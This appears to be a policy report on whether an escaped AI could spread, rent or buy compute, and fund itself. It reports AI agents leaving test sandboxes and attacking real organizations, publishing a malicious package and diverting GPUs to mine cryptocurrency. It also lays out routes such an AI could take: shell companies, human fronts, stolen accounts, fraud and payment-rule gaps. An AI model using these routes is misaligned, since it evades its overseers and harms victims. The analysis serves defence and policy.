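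Shared software also makes averages misleading. Suppose 0.2% of hosts are vulnerable for 51 weeks of the year and 10% are vulnerable in the remaining week. The yearly average is just under 0.4%, which looks safe in the example. But in that one week, each copy would find about 25 times as many openings as it would at the average rate, and the copies made then could still be running after the patch came out.

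A single patch can block a conventional computer worm everywhere, because the worm uses the same method on every machine. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that defenders lose this advantage against agents that can adapt at each step. For such an agent, $v$ is the share of hosts with at least one flaw it knows how to use, so an organization that fixes the most publicized flaw may still be vulnerable through another.

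A case from Taiwan suggests that agents already work in this way. Suspected Chinese-linked hackers used freely available agent software against Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central's summary of research by the Israeli security company Dream. Up to eight agents at a time searched public vulnerability databases for methods that suited their targets, and changed tactics when one failed. In four days, they took over more than 85 user accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. People launched the operation and the agents did not copy themselves, so the case is evidence that agents can adapt, but not that they can spread on their own.

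The formula leaves out some factors that would slow the spread. The copies would compete for the same limited supply of GPU servers, and the first break-ins would alert other owners. The formula also leaves out copies that an AI sets up on rented computers, which patching would not prevent.

### Attacks on whole networks

After breaking into one machine, an attacker usually has to move through the victim's network, collecting passwords and permissions, until it reaches the systems it needs. AISI tests this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attacker must take 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to complete control of a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

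No model had completed "The Last Ones" before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range involving industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

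The test networks had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. The models were also given network access at the start, so they did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the tests could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to add monitoring and active defenders to later test networks.

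A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps independently had a 2% chance of alerting somebody who then stopped the attack, the attacker would get through all of them about 52% of the time. At 5% per step, that falls to about 19%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue for more investment in detection partly because small improvements could greatly reduce an attacker's chances. The benefit would be smaller if a capable agent learned which actions caused alarms and avoided them, or if it finished before anyone read the alerts.

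AISI's results apply most directly to badly defended organizations, which are common. A second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, is among the most basic protections. Yet Help Net Security reports that only 23% of the outside companies that organizations rely on had fully fixed missing second factors on their cloud accounts. Half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions that Verizon examined took nearly eight months or longer to fix.

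### What let the test agents in

Several AI developers discovered in 2026 that agents had attacked real organizations during tests. These organizations had not agreed to take part, so the incidents give some indication of how ordinary defenses perform against a current model. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to PBS, the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They were trying to find a hidden piece of information in a network they had been told was fictional.

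OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to get out of their sandbox, but Anthropic's models already had internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no access, but the test environment's setup allowed it. The models then got into the victims' systems with what Anthropic called basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

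Strong passwords and a second login factor would probably have stopped an attack through a weak password. It is harder to judge whether better security would have stopped another of the methods. SecurityWeek reports that one victim, a security company, installed a malicious Python package that Claude had published. Programmers routinely download packages from public collections. Fast patching would not have helped, because the attack came through new software rather than an old flaw. The company would have needed to review outside code before installing it, or to run it on a machine with no access to anything important.

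Even where basic security would have blocked the method an agent used, it might not have stopped the agent. These models took an easy route because one was available, and the incidents don't show what they would have done without it. An agent with a fixed target might have looked for a harder way in, while one that only needed somewhere to run would more likely have moved on to another victim. The share of hosts that are vulnerable therefore matters a lot for how far such an agent can spread.

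Detection was poor. Axios reports that the two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic found all three only after beginning its review on July 23, so some may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had run these tests without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, which removed one chance to catch the intrusions earlier.

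AISI had a similar incident during its own tests in July, but caught it by watching outgoing data. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. By the time it noticed, some agents had been active outside the test for a sustained period. AISI had been comparing seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 cases of agents acting without authorization against real people or organizations.

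AI Central reports that Meta also disclosed an escape during its own tests, but gives no details of how the models got out or whom they affected.

### Using AI to find and fix flaws

The abilities that help a model attack a network can also help the network's owner secure it. When AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its cloud systems, every model found something worth patching. AISI concluded that almost any recent model would be useful to defenders, so organizations do not need to wait for access to the most restricted ones.

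The developers of the strongest models have nonetheless tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Daybreak program has a similar aim. Such programs can also help when safeguards block defenders' work. AI Central reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to examine the attackers' material because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face had to run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead.

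Glasswing has found many more flaws than can be shown to have been fixed. According to Garrity, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but its public ledger opened in May with only 1,611 entries and had not grown since. He could trace 126 findings to published CVEs, and only one of those flaws had been exploited. More than 150 findings were past Anthropic's own disclosure deadline.

The 126 CVE numbers do not measure how many flaws have been repaired. A CVE number shows that a flaw is public, but not whether users have installed a patch, and a maker can fix a flaw quietly without requesting a number. Some of the 23,019 findings may also turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. The number of computers that Glasswing has made safer is therefore unknown, and could be much larger or much smaller than the published figures suggest.

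Qualys records repairs, but not which ones were due to AI. In 2025 its customers fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them as exploited, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew by 78%, so the share fixed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi concludes that people working through approvals and scheduled maintenance have reached a limit, and recommends automated repair. Qualys sells automated repair products, but the longer patching times Verizon reported point to the same bottleneck.

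Finding more flaws could make the patching bottleneck worse. VulnCheck recorded 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and each one may require work from every organization that uses the affected software. The number of newly exploited flaws has so far risen by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. They had also exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, which is close to the normal rate.

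Garrity takes this as evidence that people have exaggerated the danger of AI-assisted discovery, but he acknowledges that evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear and that the strongest models were not yet widely available. His figures are reassuring about the first half of 2026 but a weak guide to what will happen once attackers have models as strong as these.

Models can write and test patches, which saves time for small teams that maintain widely used software. They could also install patches across an organization's machines and reverse any that cause trouble. Saving time on installation would matter more for the spread threshold, but automating this step is riskier because a faulty update can stop a hospital or factory from working. The malicious Python package was also dangerous because outside code was installed quickly and without review, so an automated system would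 need a reliable way to verify where each update came from.

Rewriting programs in memory-safe languages is meant to prevent flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. In older languages such as C, a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker overwrite part of a running program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, so rewriting a program in one of them removes most of these flaws, including undiscovered ones. AI could make translating old programs cheaper, but somebody has to check that the new version behaves like the old one.

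Memory-safe rewriting would not have protected Palisade's test targets, however. All four types of flaw in that study involved faulty logic or mishandled input, not memory errors. Rewriting is most useful against some of the flaws that are hardest to patch in time, including many zero-days in operating systems and network equipment, but it does not close the simplest ways in, such as weak passwords.

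Early access helps more the longer the head start lasts. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by early May an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU had matched it in Palisade's study. Open-weight models may lag further behind at discovering new flaws, which is harder than attacking Palisade's simple targets. But if that lag were also about two months, software makers would have to find a flaw and write the patch in less than three weeks to give users the 43 days they now typically take to apply it.

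## Controls on access to compute

Patching servers does not stop an AI from paying for compute. An AI running outside its developer's control could rent chips from a cloud company, buy them from a retailer or through a shell company, steal a cloud account, or persuade a person to get chips for it. Ordinary controls such as identity checks and spending alerts apply to most of these routes. These controls tend to be stricter for large amounts of compute, so how much they limit an escaped model depends on how much hardware it needs.

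### The hardware a copy needs

The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and cloud companies commonly rent it out in servers of eight. The number of servers needed to hold the 5-terabyte model from the earlier example in memory is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{8 \times 80} \approx 7.8$$

The weights therefore fill eight servers, or 64 GPUs, and leave little room for the text the model is working on. The forum participant who suggested the 5-terabyte figure allowed for eight to twelve servers.

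Air and colleagues estimate that renting two H100s costs $5–8 an hour and renting one A100, an older Nvidia chip, costs $1–2. The last row of the table is scaled up from their H100 price.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $168–336 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $840–1,344 |
| 5-terabyte model | 64 H100s | $160–256 | $26,880–43,008 |

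Controls on compute restrict large models more than small ones. A customer renting one A100 looks like a student working on a project, but renting 64 H100s for a year would cost between $1.4 million and $2.2 million, and most suppliers would want to know something about a customer spending that much.

The large model is expensive to start running, but each agent may still be cheap because one loaded copy can work on many tasks at once. Another forum participant roughly estimated that a 10-terabyte model spread over 20 eight-GPU servers could produce about 15,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for 300 agents using 50 tokens a second each. At the same rental prices, each agent would cost about $1.30–2.10 an hour. The estimate assumes an ordinary datacenter network, and slower connections between the servers could reduce the output sharply. But if it is even roughly right, a control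 that keeps an AI from getting its first few dozen GPUs is much more useful than one that makes each GPU slightly more expensive.

An AI could use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. The training takes compute, but the smaller model then runs on much less hardware. Air and colleagues also mention switching to a different model and using more efficient software. Both of the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in their study are small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card. Epoch AI, a research organization, found in 2025 that models of this size matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

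If a misaligned AI distilled itself into a smaller model, that model would usually be less capable, especially on long tasks, and might not share the larger model's aims. But the smaller model would not have to do everything the larger one can. If it could earn or steal enough money to rent 64 GPUs, the AI could go back to running the larger model, and the hardware barrier would only have delayed it.

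### Renting under a false identity

Know-your-customer checks are the control on compute rentals. In practice, the large cloud companies mostly verify a new customer's payment card or bank account, and ask businesses for registration details. They also limit how many GPUs a new account can use and look for suspicious patterns of use. These measures protect the companies against unpaid bills and obvious fraud, but a customer with a working card and a plausible company can often satisfy them.

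Some suppliers have weaker checks. One forum participant reported renting three eight-H100 servers in the previous week without any identity check. Those 24 GPUs are too few for the 5-terabyte model but enough for many open-weight models. Some online marketplaces also accept cryptocurrency, so a customer may not need a bank card either, but these marketplaces have far fewer chips than the large cloud companies.

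RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests for the separate skills involved in self-replication, found that models from early that year struggled to pass identity checks. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That result is old, and forged documents and video calls have since become easier to produce. An AI could also use a real person's identity, whether stolen or borrowed.

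The idea of legally requiring stricter checks predates most concern about rogue AI. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using American servers. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for companies that supply compute to the largest AI developers. President Biden's order on AI that October added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models.

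The Commerce Department combined the two orders in a proposed rule on January 29, 2024. The rule would have covered American cloud companies and their foreign resellers (Akin Gump, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*), and it would have applied even to free trials (Cozen O'Connor, *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*, 2024). A company would also have had to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge would have included deliberately ignoring strong signs that a transaction could do this (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

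The rule apparently never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The rule would also have left large gaps for an escaped AI. An AI using a stolen American identity might have avoided the checks on foreigners. The reporting duty covered training, but an escaped model is already trained and only needs somewhere to run.

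Newer American rules concern access by China and other rival states. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to overseas datacenters that rent out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in any of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips to any country.

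The new rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American export controls. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The 64 GPUs in the example come to about a twelfth of that. An AI could also pose as a company from a country that is not on the list. The rule was not designed to detect AI customers, but it may help indirectly if datacenters respond by checking more carefully who owns their customers.

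Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the export-control bureau regulate remote access directly. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have relied on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan assessment that enforcing the act could require Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licenses.

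A chipmaker could set conditions on its sales without waiting for a law. CNBC reported in November that Nvidia had told buyers it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*, 2026). If Nvidia can enforce a condition like that, it could presumably also require its buyers to check the identity of everyone who rents a large number of chips, though it would still have to find out whether they were doing so.

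### Stolen accounts

Identity checks at sign-up do not stop an attacker who uses a legitimate customer's account. Someone who steals a company's cloud login can rent GPUs in that company's name, and may get more of them than a new customer could, since established customers often have higher limits. Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts this way to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

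METR (2026) disclosed a related theft from its own systems. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine. The web application for managing them, which AI had helped write, was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled this requirement and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and asked one of the agents for its API key, a code that lets a customer's software use an AI developer's models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models. The usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR the credits for free.

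The developer already knew who METR was, so even a very strict identity check would have made no difference. The theft could have been stopped earlier if somebody had noticed the unusual usage, and METR gives several reasons why nobody did. Its evaluations normally consume large amounts of model output, and its staff were used to seeing error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had exceeded those limits. The credits were free, so METR had no growing bill to alert it, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

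A business paying for its own usage would probably have noticed sooner. But universities and startups also receive free credits, and a large AI company might overlook a much bigger sum. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

The stolen usage averaged about $1,200 an hour, roughly five to seven times the rent for the 64 GPUs in the example. The comparison is loose, because developers charge more for their models than the hardware costs them. Unlike a stolen cloud account, METR's stolen API key only let the attacker send requests to models on the developer's own computers. An escaped AI could not have used it to run its own weights, and the developer could cancel the key at any time.

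Such a key could still help an AI get around the hardware barrier. A small model on a cheap rented chip could handle routine work and send its hardest problems to a much stronger model at the victim's expense. The developer's safeguards might block some of those requests.

METR describes the March attacker as an outsider, and nothing in its account suggests that an AI was acting on its own. In May, attackers targeted METR in a longer campaign. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. They relied heavily on agents to look for flaws in METR's public systems. METR learned of the campaign from a tip and shut down nearly all of its public services while it investigated. It found no evidence that these attackers reached any private data.

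An AI could also hijack GPU servers directly, and the main controls on that are patching and intrusion detection. As with a stolen cloud account, the owner can cut off the AI's access once they discover the theft, so the AI would have to keep finding new victims or move to compute that nobody else has a claim to.

### Buying chips

If an AI controlled its own chips, no cloud company could cut it off by closing its account. In a 2024 analysis, METR argued that rogue agents could buy GPUs from retailers and through shell companies, which hide the buyer's identity. Shops rarely ask people buying gaming cards for identification. But the most powerful gaming cards have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the 5-terabyte model would need nearly 160 of them, and linking that many would be slow and awkward. Retail purchases are therefore much better suited to small models.

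Sellers of datacenter chips vet their customers more closely. An eight-GPU server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and a seller may check the buyer's company registration, credit and compliance with export rules. A shell company can provide the registration, but a credit history, a believable business and a place to deliver the machines are harder to provide.

This route also depends on people to unpack the chips, install them and keep them running. A human front can pass an identity check with genuine documents, so this method is hard to catch at the point of sale. The usual control is to ask who ultimately owns the company or pays for the order, but the front may not know the true answer, especially if the AI has hired them to run what looks like an ordinary startup.

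The threat of prison can deter human fronts, whereas few comparable deterrents work against software. Fronts might also become suspicious, demand more money, go to the police or keep the chips for themselves. An AI that uses more fronts gets more hardware but takes more of these risks.

The best evidence of how well human-level adversaries can evade chip controls comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. But even 10,000 chips with the H100's memory could hold about 150 copies of the 5-terabyte model.

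Nvidia's billing figures provide less direct evidence. NDTV Profit reports that JPMorgan observed the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers in Singapore rising from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls took effect. Some of the increase could reflect chips on their way to China, but a billing address does not show where a chip went, and international companies have ordinary reasons to handle payments through Singapore. Nvidia stopped publishing these figures in July 2025.

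Well-known customers may also divert chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a datacenter company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. If the allegations are true, the chips were supplied with help from a company that had a real business and a relationship with its supplier, which a new shell company could not easily imitate.

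These cases suggest that organized groups of people can get thousands of chips past export controls. They are weaker evidence about what an AI that has just escaped could do. Smugglers have money, bank accounts, trading partners and perhaps sometimes a state's support, whereas the AI would have to acquire all of these. But it would need only a few dozen chips at first, and could get them in whichever country had the loosest controls.

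Location checks are one proposed improvement. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require them for exported AI chips. In one version, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time $t$ between message and answer sets a maximum distance $d$ between the chip and the server:

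$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers and cannot be in Beijing. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless they have extracted the secret that identifies the chip.

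Such a check could show that a chip was missing from the datacenter that bought it, but not who was using the chip. A rented server in Virginia running an escaped model would pass, because the server would be where its owner said it was. Chips sold without the feature would also remain untracked unless their owners agreed to add it.

Governments could also require sellers to report large purchases, as American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A buyer could evade this rule by splitting an order. If the reporting threshold were 64 GPUs, eight shell companies could each buy one eight-GPU server without any seller filing a report. If every seller had to report smaller orders too, the authority receiving the reports might notice that some buyers shared an address or source of money. But it would have to find those links among the purchases of many universities, hospitals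 and small companies.

### Whether rentals can be policed

Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how much these controls could achieve. One conceded that it was hard to stop AI agents from making money through crime, but thought it was relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. This participant also thought a larger population of agents would be easier to detect and shut down.

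Others replied that stopping the payments would require controlling rentals and purchases of single eight-GPU servers, which are very common. The servers running a large model might not need high-speed links between them, so looking only for large, tightly connected clusters might miss them. An AI could also have people collect chips bought in shops or set up fake AI startups. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated gaming cards, other countries might keep looser rules to attract business.

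The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the participant who listed these methods claimed only that it might be difficult to stop roughly human-level AIs from getting any compute at all. He did not expect rogue AIs to get as much as 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought the world could keep them away from most of the supply. He also expected this to become easier as companies handled newer chips more carefully. Someone could accept his claim and still think that controls on payments could keep rogue AIs small.

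For now, the evidence mostly supports those who doubt that rentals can be stopped. The forum example of 24 H100s rented without an identity check is only an anecdote, but the American proposal to require such checks for foreign customers seems to have stalled. The more optimistic view depends largely on what governments and cloud companies could do if they tried. One participant argued that a world capable of agreeing to slow down AI development could also agree to cut off rogue agents. Another thought this might be considerably harder, since a slowdown mainly requires a few large developers to cooperate, while an agent could get compute from any one careless supplier.

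Stricter checks would also burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compared the 2024 proposal to the rules for banks and warned that it could be burdensome. The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxy services, which some people use to protect their privacy, and the systems that look up website addresses. Large cloud companies can afford compliance departments, but small ones might have to raise prices or turn away foreign customers.

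Identity checks create a security problem because companies have to collect passports and other documents that thieves can steal. The stolen documents could then help someone else, possibly an AI, pass another company's check. Customers with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents, would have to trust every company that held their records. Monitoring what customers run would reveal more than identity checks do, but it would also expose confidential work, such as research on medical records.

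Governments could reduce these burdens by applying the strictest checks only to large GPU rentals. A rule covering customers who rent eight or more datacenter GPUs would not affect most students and hobbyists, but would catch an attempt to rent the 5-terabyte model's 64 GPUs from one company. It would work better if companies could share information about customers who split their rentals among several providers, though that would mean sharing more private information. The rule would not cover small models. An agent running on a single A100 might face no control except the price of $1–2 an hour, and extending the checks to rentals of that size would affect nearly everyone who uses a GPU in the cloud.

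## Resistance to fraud and deception

Even an agent running on one cheap rented chip needs a dollar or two an hour to pay for it. It could earn the money lawfully, steal it, or trick somebody into sending it. Deception is especially useful because it can bring access as well as money. An employee who believes a false message might pay a fake invoice, reveal a password, or install a program. An agent that cannot break into a well-patched network may still be able to get in by deceiving someone who has access.

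### Ways to get money

The FBI collects internet crime complaints from victims, most of them American. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.9 billion in losses from about a million complaints. The table below uses its figures for fraud and extortion. Business email fraud, usually called business email compromise, means impersonating or hijacking a business email account, typically to redirect a payment.

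| Source of income | Evidence of scale | Skill needed | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online work | About $200 in a week for one blog-writing agent | Work that clients will pay for | Low if the work is good, though platforms check identities |
| Business email fraud | $3.05 billion in 24,768 complaints, about $123,000 each | Research on a company, a convincing message, a bank account to receive the money | High once the real supplier asks for its payment |
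| Extortion | $122 million in 89,129 complaints, about $1,400 each | Little for mass threats, more for stealing private data | Immediate, because the victim has to know about the threat |
| Cryptocurrency theft | About $1.5 billion in one 2025 theft | Expert hacking for large thefts, less for careless owners | Immediate on a public ledger, but hard to reverse |

The extortion figure leaves out ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The FBI records only $32 million in ransomware losses and warns that this is artificially low, since it normally excludes lost business and some victims report no amount. In Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that agents could also search public and leaked data for affairs and other secrets. That would make blackmail easier to prepare, but a victim may still call the police instead of paying.

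North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Few criminals could manage a theft like this. Even those who succeed then have to spend or convert coins that investigators can follow from one address to the next.

### Lawful work

Qu and colleagues take recent benchmarks as evidence that agents can already cover their costs on a range of paid tasks. One of these, the Remote Labor Index, tests agents on real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept, and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better. But a freelancer needs a high success rate as well as a positive income. An agent that disappointed 39 of every 40 clients would lose its account because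 of bad reviews, even if it cost very little to run.

Benchmarks also test isolated tasks. A self-sustaining agent would have to find clients, deliver the work and collect payment week after week while prices and platform rules changed. Qu and colleagues add that other people could trick the agent into giving away its money. METR's four-day business trials, in which Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing, came closer to these conditions than most benchmarks.

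AI agents also face obstacles to getting paid. Freelance platforms use identity checks and puzzles to keep out automated accounts, and an agent can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids the need for a bank account because whoever holds its secret key controls the money. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Sigil Wen launched Conway, a platform on which agents can use their own wallets to pay for servers and access to AI models. Conway makes it easier for an agent to spend money without a human account holder, but the agent still has to earn that money.

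An agent with spare computing power can make money without clients. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had diverted some of its training GPUs to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall flagged the unusual traffic. The case suggests that an agent can find a way to make money without being asked, but it is weak evidence that the agent could support itself. Mining on GPUs usually earns less than the GPUs cost to rent, so it is profitable only when someone else pays for them.

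### The email-fraud estimate

In its 2024 analysis of rogue agents, METR estimated that 5% of business email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With the FBI's figures for 2025, the calculation is

$$0.05 \times \$3.047 \text{ billion} \approx \$152 \text{ million}$$

This is a little below METR's estimate. But many victims never report their losses, and most victims outside the United States have no reason to report them to the FBI. If true worldwide losses were only a third higher than the FBI's total, 5% of them would be about $200 million, so METR's figure is a plausible estimate of that share.

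It is much less clear that an AI could steal 5% of the money lost to email fraud. At the average loss, it would need about 1,240 successful frauds a year, or 24 a week. Victims linked only 135 of the 2025 email-fraud complaints to AI. These accounted for $30 million, or about 1% of total losses, so a single AI would have to steal about five times that amount. The true AI share is probably higher, since people often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message.

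The thief also keeps less than the victim loses. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it, and in 2025 it froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. If an AI lost the same 58% of its $152 million, it would keep about $64 million. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the team handled fewer than 1% of the year's fraud complaints and is most likely to succeed when fraud is reported quickly.

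Bank accounts may be the tightest constraint. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving false instructions by email. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner, also a fraud victim, had been tricked into forwarding $1 million to Hong Kong. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked the payment with the sending bank, which then recalled it. A criminal who reuses an account risks losing everything sent to it, so an operation committing 24 frauds a week needs a steady supply of new accounts. An AI might get them as in the Missouri case, by tricking account owners into moving stolen money without knowing it.

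Running such a business takes planning and predicting what banks and investigators will do. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents were significantly weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgment, stealth or modeling an adversary. An AI with these weaknesses would struggle to reach 5% of the market quickly.

An AI could survive on much less, however. A thousandth of the FBI's total is about $3 million a year, or roughly 25 average frauds. Even if the AI lost a quarter of that to accomplices and freezes, the rest would more than cover a year's rent for the 64 H100s in the earlier example. The 5% figure therefore matters more for how large a population of agents could grow than for whether one could keep going.

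### North Korean remote workers

North Korea has sent thousands of people around the world to get remote IT jobs under false identities and earn money for its weapons program. These workers are a useful comparison for an AI because they face some of the same obstacles. They can do the work, but they cannot use their real names or be paid openly.

They get around these obstacles with stolen identities and local helpers. Employers send a company laptop to an address in the United States, where a helper keeps it running so the worker can control it from abroad. In July 2025, an American court sentenced one of these helpers, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation had helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

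A job like this gives the worker a salary and access to the employer's network. The FBI reports that some of the workers stole confidential data and helped other cybercriminals. According to Mandiant's figures, intrusions by such workers and by spies often go unnoticed for months. Many employers' identity checks have evidently failed against determined people backed by a government.

An escaped AI would start without a government's money or network of helpers, and it would have to fake any video interview. The FBI describes interviews in which a candidate's lip movements or coughs did not match the audio, but better software will remove such clues. However, an AI could hold many jobs at once and would never need to sleep. Employers could ask new staff to collect their laptops in person, which would force the AI to find a human accomplice for each job.

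### Controls on payments

The best-measured fraud control is the United Kingdom's rule on who pays when a customer is tricked into sending money to a criminal. Banks used to refuse many refunds because the customer had authorized the payment. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This gives the receiving bank a financial reason to find criminals among its own customers, whether they are people or software.

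Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned, compares the first year of the rule with 2023. The value of these frauds was about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks and other payment firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. The number of fraudulent payments fell less than their value, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of small frauds.

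The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes may have caused part of the fall. Frontier Economics gives two reasons to think the rule caused at least some of it: the largest reductions came at firms that had the most fraud beforehand, and firms said the rule had influenced their spending. The figures cannot yet cover long-running investment frauds, since many victims had not discovered them when the evaluators collected the data.

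The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses covered by the reimbursement rule. Across all the frauds that Frontier Economics measured, including payments outside the rule, the share reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%.

Those exclusions matter a lot for an AI looking for money. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, but the PSR says it excludes international payments and business transactions. It therefore doesn't protect most companies that lose money to email fraud. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most payments between two accounts belonging to the same person. A criminal can persuade the victim to open an account at an exchange, move money there and send it on as cryptocurrency.

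Some fraud may already have moved into these gaps. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* concludes that the fall in fraud probably outweighed any such shift and the added costs combined, though the size of the shift is uncertain. Criminals already strongly favoured some banks over others before the rule began. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that in the first half of 2024, smaller firms received fraudulent payments at 41 times the rate of the 14 largest banking groups, measured by value. An AI would need only one such firm to accept its accounts, so the average quality of British banks would be a poor guide to its chances.

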